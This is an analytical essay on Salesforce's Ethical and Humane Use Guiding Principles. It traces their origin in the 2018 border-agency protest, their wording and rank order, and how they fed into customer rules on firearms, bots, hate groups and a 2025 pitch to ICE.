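# Salesforce's Ethical and Humane Use Guiding Principles and their role in policy decisions

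## Why Salesforce wrote the principles, and who chose them

Salesforce's Ethical and Humane Use Guiding Principles are commitments to human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion. The American software company adopted them after a staff protest in 2018. It says its Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology uses them to decide what customers may do with its products and how its own teams should design those products.

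Salesforce, founded in 1999, sells online software that other organisations use to keep records on the people they deal with and to communicate with them. Its customers include companies, charities, universities and government agencies. The customers supply the data and decide whom to contact, recruit or turn away, so Salesforce is only indirectly involved in any harm that follows. But it is more involved than a firm that sells a product and has no further contact with the buyer, because it runs the service from day to day, writes the contract and can refuse to renew it. Its employees raised this point in 2018.

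### The letter about the border agency

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) became a Salesforce customer in March 2018. Within a few months, the Trump administration's practice of separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border was a national scandal, and more than 650 Salesforce employees signed a letter about it to the chief executive, Marc Benioff. Meyer (2018) reproduced the letter's main passages in *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities*. The employees asked Salesforce to re-examine its contractual relationship with CBP and to speak out against the agency's practices, writing, "We cannot cede responsibility for the use of the technology we create." They appealed to equality, then one of the company's four core values alongside trust, customer success and innovation.

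Benioff turned them down on 27 June, in a memo that Bloomberg obtained and Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is 'Proud' of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018) carried the next day. He called the separations immoral and said he had written to the White House and given money to legal groups helping the families. But he would not reconsider the contract because, he said, CBP did not use Salesforce's software to carry out the separations. In a July Twitter post quoted in MediaPost's *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer*, he said he had included employees in a review of CBP's use of the software and had found no work on family separation. He added that Salesforce had no agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country.

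Benioff judged the contract by what the software did. The employees shared that concern, but they also objected to doing business with an agency that behaved this way, and a finding that CBP used Salesforce for something else does not answer that objection. It is also not obvious how clear-cut the finding was. Bloomberg described the contract as supplying tools for recruiting and communications. Meyer's longer list included tools for managing border activities, which are harder than recruiting software to separate from what happens at the border. Neither report covers how CBP used the tools.

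Salesforce pledged $1 million to organisations helping separated families and offered to match its employees' donations. One intended recipient, the Texas immigrant-aid group RAICES, refused $250,000 unless Salesforce cancelled the contract, and accused the company of trying to "buy your way out of ethical responsibility", as Fortune (2018) reported in July. RAICES also said the employees had asked for cancellation, but in the letter as published, the signatories asked only for a re-examination, which Benioff could say he had carried out.

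### The Office and where it sat

In July 2018 Benioff announced the Office. The most detailed account of his intentions is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study of Salesforce. It treats the letter as the catalyst and reports that Benioff wanted to avoid "ethics whack-a-mole", his phrase for dealing with each controversy separately as it surfaced somewhere in the business. A central office could look for problems in advance. This responded to the letter's general complaint but left its specific complaint about CBP unresolved. CIO's *Marc Benioff calls for "ethical and humane use of technology"* remarked that some people might take offence at Benioff speaking of humane technology while Salesforce kept CBP as a customer. He had promoted the Office that autumn, and Computer Weekly's *Dreamforce 18 Benioff calls for inclusive capitalism* reports that he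 told the company's annual conference on 25 September that every technology company must answer for its moral values.

The Office began inside Salesforce's Office of Equality, whose responsibilities included diversity and equal pay. Tony Prophet, the Chief Equality Officer, ran the new office while the company looked for a permanent head. Salesforce chose Paula Goldman, who had led a lab on technology and society at Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder. According to Salesforce's announcement, she started as Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer on 7 January 2019, reporting to Prophet. She had already sat on the Ethical Use Advisory Council (the Council), a group of employees, executives and outside experts that advises the Office but does not make decisions. The Office worked first on customer policy, where its main tool is the Acceptable Use Policy, the contract terms that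 prohibit certain uses of Salesforce's services.

By 2021 Salesforce had moved the Office out of Equality and into the part of the company that builds and markets products. According to the World Economic Forum, this was to give it more direct influence over product policy, design and development. The move also brought related work under Goldman, whom CXOTalk's *Paula Goldman, Salesforce* lists as an executive vice president of product as well as the company's ethics chief. That work included the ethical AI practice Kathy Baxter had been building among the company's AI researchers since 2016, two years before the letter, and a separate group under user experience that made products accessible to disabled people. The Office's early place in Equality probably still influenced the principles, since staff from the Office of Equality drafted them.

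### From human rights covenants to a list of five

Salesforce already had four core values when it wrote the five principles. Goldman said in Salesforce (2020), a feature on the company's news site, that those values "weren't specific enough to help us navigate the difficult situations that arise". The CBP dispute supports her explanation. The employees invoked equality, and Benioff agreed with them about the separations but kept the contract. Equality as a value doesn't determine how closely a product must be tied to a wrong before its maker has to act, and "customer success", read literally, is a reason to keep any customer.

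According to the World Economic Forum's case study, a few members of Salesforce's Office of Equality drafted the principles with outside consultants from Principia, an ethics advisory firm. They started from existing human rights documents, including two United Nations treaties that turn universal rights into obligations on states: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its counterpart for economic, social and cultural rights. They also used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what is expected of companies. *Meet the Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology*, a lesson on Salesforce's public training site, also lists the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The group drew a shortlist of candidate principles from these documents.

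In its summary of the project, *Pioneering technology, responsibly*, the consultancy Principia Advisory writes that it also tested the principles on some of Salesforce's live business decisions. It then used those test cases, together with the Council, to work out a framework for later decisions. Testing a draft this way is sensible, because a principle that everyone endorses in the abstract may not help anyone decide about a real contract. Principia does not name the decisions or say whether any principle changed as a result, so readers cannot judge how hard the test was.

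Salesforce then sent a survey on ethical use to its whole staff, about 30,000 people at the time, and asked them to "stack-rank" the candidate principles, which means ordering them from most to least important with no ties. Five principles came out of the survey. Since the company describes the final list as ranked and always gives it in the same sequence, human rights presumably came first and inclusion last. Salesforce and its partners have published the five winners but not the losing candidates, the number of people who replied or the method of combining their rankings. The result may therefore reflect the views of far fewer than 30,000 people, and employees may have eliminated only a couple of candidates or more than a dozen.

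Salesforce ran a second survey that October, of some 2,400 American consumers, and 93 percent agreed that companies have a responsibility to look beyond profit and affect society positively. Salesforce cited the figure in an article for the World Economic Forum's January 2019 meeting in Davos to argue that the public wanted businesses to take the lead. The survey helped make the case for an ethics office, but none of the accounts describes Salesforce using it to select the five principles.

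Nearly everything known about the drafting comes from people who took part in it or worked for Salesforce. The World Economic Forum published its case study with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, but two of the four lead authors, Rayce Smallwood and Christina Zhang, worked on the Salesforce ethics team that the study describes. Zhang is also one of the study's sources on the early days. Salesforce had paid for two of its staff to go on loan to the Forum and lead the wider project that included the case study. Principia isn't an independent source either, because it was writing about its own client. Its page and the case study share an almost identical sentence about Salesforce starting with a small but scalable commitment, so one was evidently based on the other, or both on a common source.

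The participants also describe 2018 more gently than the newspapers did. The case study describes the letter and calls the CBP contract "ongoing", but leaves out Benioff's refusal. Principia writes that he saw an opportunity to take action on the CBP issue as well as to set up the Office, which is hard to reconcile with the memo Bloomberg obtained unless "action" means donations. Salesforce's 2020 feature mentions neither the letter nor the agency, although it quotes Emily Witt, a researcher at the company who helped write the letter, on how to assess the risks of a new product. The press reports are therefore better evidence for the protest and the reply, but there is no outside reporting to check the insiders' accounts of the drafting.

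### Who decided, and when

Insiders do not quite agree on who chose the principles. On its training page, Salesforce says that employees "ultimately decided" the final Guiding Principles and ranked them. Goldman gave wider credit in 2020, saying that the company surveyed employees and "worked closely with Salesforce leadership, our Advisory Council, and external consultations" to develop the list. Principia claims to have helped establish the principles. According to the World Economic Forum, the small group wrote the shortlist and the five principles came from the survey results.

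These accounts can mostly be reconciled. A handful of staff and consultants decided which principles employees could vote on, and employees then ranked them. If the company took the top five, "ultimately decided" fairly describes the last step, but it overstates employees' part in the whole process, because the people who drew up the shortlist had already done much of the choosing. It is unclear what leadership and the Council did. They may have commented on drafts, or they may have had a say after the vote, in which case employees did not have the last word. Goldman's account is probably the safer one. She sat on the Council before she joined the company, and she had little reason to play down the employees' part, since she praised them in the same article for shaping the framework she inherited. The training page, a lesson for the general public, compresses the history into a few sentences.

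The Forum's timeline dates the "ethical use principles and framework" to August 2018 and the all-staff survey to October 2018. If the survey produced the five principles, they cannot have been final in August. Most likely, the August date refers to the shortlist or a first draft of the framework, and the list became final in October or later. That would have left time for the Council, which Salesforce says it set up in the Office's first few months, to contribute, as Goldman and Principia both say it did. But the published record does not rule out that the five were already settled in August and the survey only ranked them. In that case, employees chose only the order of the principles, and the training page is wrong. Goldman's remark that an ethical use framework "shaped by our employees" was in place when she arrived suggests that the main work was over by January 2019.

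Salesforce published the principles later, and the record of their publication is also thin. The company's Davos article of January 2019 explains why it created the Office but does not list any principles. Salesforce's *Building a More Sustainable, Equal Future for All* (2019), published on 17 April, announced the company's annual account of its social and environmental record, the *FY19 Stakeholder Impact Report*. The report's page on the Office covers the Council and the company's human rights commitment, but it does not list the five principles either. The earliest dated public statement of all five is the feature containing Goldman's explanation, which Salesforce published on 4 August 2020. (The company edited that post in February 2021, within minutes of editing the April 2019 announcement, so the change was probably routine site maintenance.) Salesforce may well have put the list on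 a web page before then, but no source supports a publication date of 2019. Based on the dates that can be established, nearly two years passed between the employee survey and the first public list.

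## What each of the five principles commits the company to

Each principle is one sentence about something Salesforce does, aims to do or opposes. Salesforce's training page gives the original wording of all five. Customers are bound by their contracts, not by the principles, so a principle affects them only once Salesforce has written a rule into the Acceptable Use Policy or built a limit into a product. The sentences are so short that a single word, such as "direct" or "knowingly", can decide whether a principle applies.

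### Human rights

Salesforce works "to ensure the direct use of our technologies upholds equal and inalienable protections". The wording is close to "equal and inalienable rights" in the preamble of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Salesforce does not list the protections it has in mind. Customers are the main users of the software, so Salesforce can keep this commitment only by controlling what they do with it.

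The main limit is "direct use". According to the World Economic Forum, the Office considers how directly the use of Salesforce's technology is linked to the harm in any concern, so direct use means that the technology is closely involved in the harm. A customer that does harm without the software falls outside the principle, however much it pays Salesforce. Benioff made much the same distinction when he kept the border agency's contract in 2018.

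Suppose an interior ministry detains protesters without trial. Keeping its arrest list in Salesforce's software would be direct use, while answering passport enquiries with it would not. If the ministry used the software to recruit prison guards and schedule their shifts, people could reasonably disagree about whether that was direct, because the software would help to run the prisons without picking out anyone for detention. The Office's question allows for degrees of directness, but neither Salesforce nor the Forum has published how direct the use must be before the company has to act.

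### Harm through a business relationship

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the drafters used as a starting point, are broader. Under Principle 13, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms through their own activities. They should also try to prevent or reduce harms "directly linked to their operations, products or services" through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to those harms.

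The UN principles also use the word "directly", and they make a company answerable for harm done by a customer only if the harm is linked to the company's business. The link can run through any of the company's operations or services, even if its technology is not used to inflict the harm. In the hypothetical ministry, using Salesforce to schedule the guards would probably link the company to the detentions, but using it to answer passport enquiries probably would not.

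The two differ more in what the company must do next. Under Principle 19, a company linked to a harm should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's behaviour. If it has too little, it should seek more, for instance by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how severe the abuse is, how much it depends on the customer and whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm. Salesforce's sentence includes none of these steps. It gives the company a reason to stop a particular use, but not to press a customer about its conduct in general or end the relationship. The UN commentary also states that good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights, so the $1 million Salesforce pledged to help separated families would not have made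 up for any such failure connected with the contract.

Salesforce has accepted the broader duties in a different document. Salesforce's *Human Rights Policy*, last reviewed in December 2025, commits the company to a programme based on the UN principles and to looking for human rights problems in its "own operations and business relationships". Yet its passage on products describes the task as understanding how customers use them and "the direct impacts of our technologies in the world", and Salesforce's *Ethical Use Policy* page has the same phrase. An employee objecting to a customer today could cite the general commitment, and a manager defending the contract could cite the passage on products. (The policy offers a remedy only where Salesforce may have caused or contributed to a harm, but that is no retreat from the UN principles, which set the same limit on remedies.)

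### Privacy

On privacy, Salesforce says it pushes "the frontier of privacy best practice in our product design" in order "to enable customers to protect individuals' data". This commits its product designers to providing privacy tools, but customers decide what to collect, who may see it and which protections to switch on. The principle contains no prohibitions, so Salesforce still meets it if a customer ignores every privacy setting.

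This division of work is reasonable because the customer knows why it holds the data, and a supplier that policed its customers' records would have to read them. European data protection law similarly separates the organisation that decides how to use personal data from the one that processes the data on its behalf.

The privacy principle doesn't protect people from the customer that holds their data. For example, a hypothetical warehouse company uses Salesforce to record which workers attend union meetings, and consults the list when it chooses whom to dismiss. It encrypts the list and lets only three managers see it. These measures keep the data from outsiders, but the managers can still use it to decide whom to dismiss. The human rights principle might cover this case, since the employer is using the software directly against its workers.

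The UN's guidance covers this kind of case more clearly. A 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council gives the example of an employer who uses social networking tools to monitor and intimidate staff, and concludes that technology companies must anticipate and address harms from the use of their products. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project on technology companies, goes further and says that a company may itself be causing or contributing to a harm that someone else commits with its product, and should then act to stop it. On that view, giving customers the means to protect data is not always enough. Salesforce can't easily treat privacy as separate from human rights, because its own *Human Rights Policy* calls privacy a fundamental human right.

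### Safety

The safety principle is an "aim to protect humans from direct harm from the use of our technology". It applies to product teams, who can design products to avoid hazards, and to the staff who write rules for customers. Salesforce does not define harm, which certainly includes physical injury and may include financial loss or distress. "Direct" describes how the harm follows from the use of the software, whereas in the human rights principle it describes how the customer uses the software.

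Imagine an agency that schedules home nurses with Salesforce's software. A fault drops a diabetic patient from the schedule, nobody brings her insulin, and she ends up in hospital. The software has then caused direct harm on any reading of the term. Now suppose the software works perfectly, and a manager uses its accurate cost reports to cut visits to unprofitable patients, one of whom falls and lies undiscovered for a day. Salesforce could plausibly call that harm indirect, because the manager made the decision that the reports informed.

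Salesforce does not seem to read "direct" that strictly. It bars retailers from using its e-commerce software to sell assault weapons to private individuals, even though a shooting would depend on a later choice by the buyer. Salesforce credits the rule to its ethical framework but does not name the principle behind it. Either "direct harm" includes foreseeable harm that others do with a customer's products, or the rule is based on something other than the safety principle.

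### Honesty

Salesforce said it would "oppose the use of our technology to knowingly spread disinformation or conspiracy theories", a principle it later replaced with one on transparency. The principle applies to what users do and includes no promise that Salesforce itself will be honest. "Oppose" is weaker than "prohibit", since a company can oppose something without acting against it.

The word "knowingly" limits this principle most. For example, a parents' group might use Salesforce's marketing software to email 50,000 households a warning that the town's water is poisoned. If tests show that the water is safe but the parents sincerely distrust them, the principle does not apply, because the parents do not know that their claim is false. It would apply to a bottled-water seller who sent the same email after reading the test results and believing them, even though both emails would mislead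 the households equally.

The honesty principle judges users by what they knew, which fits awkwardly with the standard Salesforce applies to itself. In the 2020 feature, the company says it anchors its work on "intention vs. impact", meaning that the effects of its actions matter whatever it intended. The leniency towards users protects people who make honest mistakes, and it spares Salesforce from ruling on the truth of every message its customers send. But Salesforce then has to establish what a customer believed, which is often harder than establishing whether a claim is true.

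The term "conspiracy theories" makes the wording even harder to apply, because people who spread such theories usually believe them. The principle exempts most of these people if "knowingly" means knowing that the theory is false, but almost none of them if it only means knowing what they are sending.

### Inclusion

"We create opportunity through equal access to technology" is the shortest of the five principles and has no qualifier. It commits Salesforce, mostly its product teams, to promoting equal access, but doesn't specify whose access should be equal. It could mean that disabled people can use the products, or that Salesforce treats potential customers alike. It can't mean that everyone gets the software, because Salesforce charges for it.

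Suppose, in another invented case, that a lawful group campaigns to drive a religious minority out of the country and wants to buy the software at the normal price to recruit members. Turning the group away breaches the inclusion principle if inclusion means treating customers alike, but selling to it breaches the principle if inclusion means widening opportunity for the people the technology affects. The other four principles don't clearly settle the matter. The members believe what they say, and a recruitment email does not directly injure anyone. The best argument for refusal is human rights, but a legal membership drive is not obviously a violation of anyone's rights. Salesforce's customer rules are much clearer. Its Acceptable Use Policy, formally the *Acceptable Use and External-Facing Services Policy*, bans hate-related material and material advocating discrimination.

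### When two principles conflict

Sometimes two principles apply to the same case and lead to different decisions. For example, tenants might report death threats that a property company's staff sent through Salesforce's messaging tools. Salesforce could look for such threats by scanning every message its customers send. Safety is a reason to scan, since the threats harm people directly through Salesforce's technology. Privacy is a reason not to, because Salesforce would be searching through information it had promised to help customers protect, such as details of strangers' debts and medical appointments.

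Privacy comes second and safety third in the published order, which is presumably the employees' ranking. If a higher principle always beat a lower one, Salesforce could never run the scan, however many threats it would catch, and few people would accept that. If the ranking only gives privacy more weight, it doesn't specify how much more. An employee who thought privacy slightly more important than safety would have submitted the same ranking as one who thought it ten times more important. Appealing to human rights, the top principle, doesn't help either, because the Universal Declaration protects both privacy and the security of the person, so both sides can cite it.

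Salesforce writes that employees ranked the principles ("prioritized them in stack rank order"), and the World Economic Forum also calls them "prioritized", but no published account describes the Office using the order as a tie-breaker. The Office's assessment questions, as the Forum lists them, include how strongly a practice conflicts with the company's values or principles, but none refers to rank. Salesforce also ranks the goals in its company-wide planning document, which the Forum says is meant to signal their importance to employees. The ranking of the principles may have had no other function.

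There are good reasons not to use the ranking as a tie-breaker. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that there is no universally accepted hierarchy of principles. The training framework in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) instead has participants explain which requirement matters most in a particular context and why they find the trade-off acceptable. It also matters who does the ranking. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared AI guidelines from public bodies, experts and private organisations and found that their priorities differed. Salesforce's employees are only one group with a stake in its decisions, and the tenants might well have put safety first.

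The report to the UN Human Rights Council offers a more useful approach. It recommends that a measure against one human rights harm not cause another and that, where this is unavoidable, companies draw on the human rights community's experience with competing rights. Here that suggests a narrower measure than a general scan, such as examining the property company's messages after a tenant complains. Ranking the two principles would not have led Salesforce to this measure, which would protect the tenants while intruding far less on everyone else's privacy.

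### Can such short principles decide anything?

The most serious objection to the five principles is that they can support opposite decisions. In the case of the border agency's contract, an employee could argue from the first principle that family separation violates inalienable protections and that recruiting software helps staff the agency responsible. An executive could reply from the same principle that recruiting is not direct use. They would disagree about what "direct" means, and the principle doesn't define it.

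Mittelstadt makes a general version of this objection about AI principles, and it applies equally well to a list that covers all of a company's software. People can agree on words like "fairness" and "dignity" while holding incompatible views of what they require, and the disagreement surfaces only when someone has to act. Agreement on a principle therefore does not justify the rules a company later derives from it, and each rule needs its own defence. If Mittelstadt is right, the employee survey supports the five headings but gives very little support to any particular decision about a customer. Medicine has short principles too, but it also has professional boards, licensing and a long record of cases to give them meaning. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites other scholars' related warning that companies can publish an ethics statement as a substitute for real accountability.

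Goldman responds in the 2020 feature that "ethics is not a checklist, it's a mindset". The principles are meant to guide a process in which the Office also consults the people affected, studies how customers use the product and considers opposing views. She says the goal is a culture in which everyone at the company thinks through the consequences of its technology. The World Economic Forum's case study, which Salesforce staff co-wrote, nearly concedes the objection when it says that the separate principles Salesforce writes for particular products can be more precise and better at guiding action.

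Goldman has some academic support. Elizabeth Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, accepts that high-level principles are a weak starting point for detailed rules but argues that they are valuable mainly for their influence on professional culture. This is a fair defence of having the list, because an employee who knows the five principles is more likely to ask whether a product could hurt someone, and may ask early enough to change it. But a customer can't use a mindset to find out in advance whether Salesforce will refuse its business, and an employee can't use one to show that the company has broken its word. Both need the rules and decisions that come out of the process.

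## How the principles entered decisions about what customers may do

The process starts when someone raises a concern about how customers use the software. Employees can email the Office, post in a Slack channel, ask for a consultation or file a confidential report through a portal that the Office shares with the legal team. The Office's own research also turns up concerns. The World Economic Forum's case study gives the fullest account of what happens next. It describes how the company meant the process to work in 2022 but does not follow any actual rule through the steps.

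### From a complaint to a contract term

Policy staff first sort concerns by urgency, asking how much harm could occur, how soon, to whom, and what the company can do about it. They deal sooner with concerns where the possible harm is larger in scale and more intense. They also check whether an existing policy covers the concern or another team has already answered it, and they fully investigate only concerns without a precedent. This saves work, but it makes the first decision on a subject matter a lot, since staff can answer later complaints by pointing to it.

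When a new question arises, the Office interviews people, holds focus groups and listening sessions, and consults advocacy groups and outside specialists, so that the people a rule would affect have a say. It then brings a recommendation to a subcommittee of the Council, whose members comment and ask for more information. They typically meet several times, with more research in between, before they agree on what to recommend. The full Council meets only once a quarter.

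The Council's outside members include human rights advocates, academics and researchers on AI ethics. Salesforce pays them, along with the employee members below the rank of vice-president, and says the money should not stop them from holding the company to account. But they can't block anything, because the Council's recommendation goes to the company's top executives for a final decision. In 2022 those were the two co-chief executives, one of them Benioff. The case study doesn't give figures for how often they rejected a recommendation.

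If the executives approve, the Office works with the legal, sales and government affairs teams to change the Acceptable Use Policy and warn customers who may be affected. Any violation of the policy is a material breach of the customer's contract (Salesforce, 2025). The Forum says the Office also tries to help customers get back within the rules.

The Office aims to write rules for kinds of use rather than judge individual customers. For instance, it would ask whether any retailer may sell a certain rifle through the software, not whether Salesforce should keep a particular retailer. Large and small customers then face the same rule, and salespeople have less room to argue on behalf of a valued account. The drawback is that the process can handle an objection to a customer only if it is restated as an objection to a use. The 2018 letter about the border agency was partly an objection to the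 agency itself, and the process still has no obvious place for that.

### The five questions

When the Office investigates, it works through five questions, which the Forum's case study lists:

1. How direct is the link between the use of Salesforce's technology and any harm?
2. How strongly does the use conflict with the company's values or Guiding Principles?
3. How much would the proposed action do to resolve or reduce the harm?
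4. What legal and political issues does the matter raise around the world?
5. What are other leading technology companies doing about it?

The Guiding Principles appear only in the second of the five questions, alongside the core values, one of which is customer success. The Forum gives no weights or threshold, so two staff members could agree on all five answers and still make different recommendations.

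Directness effectively counts twice in a human rights case. A use only loosely linked to the harm rates low on the first question. It also shows little conflict under the second, because the human rights principle covers only direct use.

The answers to the other three questions can outweigh a principle. If a customer could buy equivalent software elsewhere within a month, refusing the customer would achieve little. If no other company has acted, the answer to the fifth question favours waiting, but companies that all ask this question could all end up waiting for each other. It makes sense to include these questions, because a refusal that helps nobody is only a gesture. But they also mean that a conflict with the principles is not enough to produce a ban. When Salesforce has no rule against something, outsiders can't tell whether the Office found no conflict or found one and decided that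 other considerations mattered more.

### The firearms rule

The best-known rule credited to this framework restricts gun sales. Fox Business' *Salesforce says some firearms can no longer be sold using company software* dates it to April 2019, three months after Goldman started work. The rule applies worldwide, but only to sales to private citizens. It covers automatic firearms, as well as semi-automatic firearms that take a detachable magazine and have any of several features, such as a folding stock or a pistol grip on a rifle. It also covers 3D-printed guns, "ghost guns" without serial numbers, and parts such as magazines that hold more than ten rounds. It does not cover ordinary bolt-action hunting rifles.

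Accounts differ on how far the rule went. Washington Free Beacon's *Salesforce Latest to Institute Corporate Gun Control* said that Salesforce would stop doing business with anyone who sold the listed guns. The clause reproduced in Futurum Group's *Salesforce Takes a Very Public Stand Against Guns* was narrower. It barred customers from using a service "to transact online sales" of the guns, so a shop could apparently sell them over the counter and still use Salesforce's software to sell other products. By July 2025 the company had changed the wording to "commercially advertise or sell", which would also cover a marketing email.

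Camping World drew the most attention of any customer. Salesforce had been promoting the outdoor retailer on its website as a leading user of its products. According to Daily Herald's *How tech giant is wading into fight over Second Amendment*, Tom Roderick, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel Nicolaus, estimated that Camping World spent more than $1 million a year on the e-commerce software. Switching could cost double that, because the retailer would have to move its data, reconfigure its systems and retrain its staff. Those are outside estimates, and Camping World did not answer reporters' questions. Salesforce softened the effect by applying the rule to existing customers only when their contracts expired. It said there were few such customers.

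A spokesperson explained the policy to Gizmodo by saying that Salesforce had reviewed similar policies in the industry and talked to people inside and outside the company (*Salesforce Bars Companies From Using Its Software to Sell Military-Style Firearms*). This explanation fits the fifth question and the consultation stage, but it mentions neither a principle nor the ethical framework that Salesforce credited more than a year later. The Daily Herald could not establish whether Goldman had helped to write the policy.

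Another possible explanation for the firearms rule is that Benioff wanted it anyway. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, he called on Twitter for a ban on the AR-15 rifle, and a month later he pledged $1 million to a group campaigning for gun control. The process could still have been genuine, since a chief executive and a review can reach the same conclusion, but this possibility makes the rule weak evidence that the process can change the minds of executives who disagree with it.

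Salesforce has not published the Office's answers to the five questions in this case, so the following is reconstructed from the public facts. Salesforce's e-commerce software handled the sale itself, so the company's link to the sale was about as direct as possible. The sale most obviously conflicted with the safety principle, if that principle is read broadly enough to cover what a buyer does later. But customer success was a reason not to restrict retailers.

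The rule was weakest on effectiveness, because a determined retailer could change supplier or sell in its shops. It would make online gun sales more expensive without stopping them. Shopify, which powered over 800,000 online shopping sites, had adopted a similar ban the year before, and the two bans together probably had more effect. Shopify's ban also settled the fifth question, because Salesforce would not be acting alone. The Second Amendment restrains governments and does not oblige a software company to serve gun sellers. But Roderick wondered whether the rule would cause political trouble in conservative states.

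Given these answers, the rule looks fairly easy to justify. It also cost Salesforce little, if it affected as few customers as the company said.

Gun groups objected. Mark Oliva of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade group, called such rules "corporate-policy virtue signaling" that discriminated against gun owners. Alan Gottlieb of the Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms complained that retailers faced blacklisting for selling legal products. He asked what would stop a company from doing the same to another product it disliked, raised the possibility of restraint of trade, and suggested that Congress step in.

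Gottlieb's question is a good one even if you support the gun rule. A retailer whose business is built on one supplier's software can't leave cheaply, which gives the supplier power over what the retailer sells. Salesforce doesn't publish its reasoning, and its executives make the final decision. Even if it consults widely and writes general rules, as it could argue, a retailer can't check whether the next rule comes from the principles or from the chief executive's politics.

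### Bots and hate groups

In the 2020 feature, Salesforce credits the framework with a second rule, which forbids customers to use its bots in a way that misleads people into thinking they are dealing with a human. The deception happens through Salesforce's own product, so the link to the harm is direct. But the rule goes beyond the honesty principle, which opposes only disinformation and conspiracy theories. A bot that passes as human while correctly telling a customer where her parcel is would break the rule without spreading either.

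The July 2025 Acceptable Use Policy has no clause about bots posing as people, but it forbids customers to impersonate others or misrepresent the source of a message. It also incorporates the separate AI Acceptable Use Policy. Its ban on misleading people about voting or the census omits the word "knowingly", which appears in the honesty principle.

The policy's bans on hateful and violent material raise a different difficulty, because someone has to decide which groups are hateful. *How Salesforce Policies Guide Ethical and Inclusive Use of Our Technology*, which explains the company's Violence and Hate Policy, says that Salesforce relies on outside experts where it can. It names one of its sources, the list of American hate groups kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation. If Salesforce learns that a customer may be breaking the rules, it investigates.

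Using outside experts protects Salesforce from the charge that it invents definitions to suit itself. But relying on a list of named groups reintroduces judgments about particular organisations, which the Office tries to avoid, and ties Salesforce to the list's reputation. Conservatives have long disputed the SPLC's judgments. 1819 News, an Alabama news site, reports that the FBI director, Kash Patel, called the SPLC a "partisan smear machine".

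In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed a shareholder proposal about Salesforce's reliance on such partners. It withdrew the proposal after Salesforce agreed to stop using the SPLC to assess corporate partnerships and charitable giving, according to Heritage's *Salesforce Ends Reliance on SPLC After Heritage Shareholder Proposal* (2025). Partnerships and donations are separate from customer rules, so Salesforce may still use the list to enforce the Violence and Hate Policy. Few shareholders seem to share the broader worry, as a proposal on the risks of denying service to customers over their views received 0.52 percent support, according to *Report on viewpoint restriction risks at Salesforce*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI.

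### The pitch to immigration enforcement

Immigration enforcement, the subject of the 2018 letter, is a much harder case for Salesforce than guns or bots were, partly because the US government is the company's biggest customer. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that tracks corporate ties to border enforcement, counts more than $48 million in Salesforce licences sold to the border agency.

In October 2025 the New York Times published details of internal Salesforce documents about a different agency, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* summarises them. In a five-page memo dated 26 August, Salesforce presented itself as well placed to help ICE with "nearly tripling its workforce by hiring 10,000 new officers and agents expeditiously". A spreadsheet listed ICE "opportunities", meaning possible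 contracts. A presentation described how AI could help the agency analyse tip-line reports and strengthen its investigations.

Salesforce did not dispute that the documents were genuine but said it could not comment on them, according to KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE*. It pointed out that it had worked with the Obama and Biden administrations and that Microsoft, IBM and Palantir also had contracts with ICE. KTVU also reports that Salesforce had worked with ICE under earlier administrations. Benioff's July 2018 denial of any agreement with the agency could still be accurate if that work took place before or after the denial.

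Employees began circulating petitions that month. The dispute resumed in February 2026, when Benioff joked at a company event in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building monitoring the international staff. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding that he drop any business with the agency. According to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026), they were "deeply troubled" by reports that Salesforce had offered AI to speed up hiring and vet tips. TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*, an opinion piece, adds that employees worried in the letter that using Agentforce, the company's platform for AI agents, to process ICE tips automatically could violate Salesforce's own policies on ethical use.

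The company's known response dealt with the joke. Its president, Robin Washington, told a staff meeting that employees had "all been heard" and that the company was "appropriately adjusting", but the quoted remarks don't mention the contracts. Briefly's *Salesforce president says company is 'appropriately adjusting' after Marc Benioff's ICE jokes* includes these quotations in its summary of Stewart's (2026) March report for Business Insider.

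Outsiders continued to put pressure on Salesforce. On 25 August, followers of the Buddhist monk Thích Nhất Hạnh, whom Benioff has called a major influence, brought a letter with over 630 signatures to the company's San Francisco headquarters (Madrid-Lilly, 2026, *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action*). Three weeks later, about 100 people protested outside the company's annual conference. It was still unclear then whether Salesforce had cancelled any ICE business, according to Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026).

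### Did anyone review it?

The Washington Examiner, KTVU and HR Brew do not mention any review of the pitch by the Office or the Council. One may have taken place in private. The process may also never have started, because the Forum describes it as beginning with a concern, and nothing requires sales staff to consult the Office before they approach a sensitive customer. Or the Office may have received complaints, treated the 2018 decision on the border agency as a precedent, and ended the matter at the triage stage.

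If the Office did take up the case, it was in an awkward position, because Benioff makes the final decision on its recommendations and the Times documents are about his own company's offer to the government.

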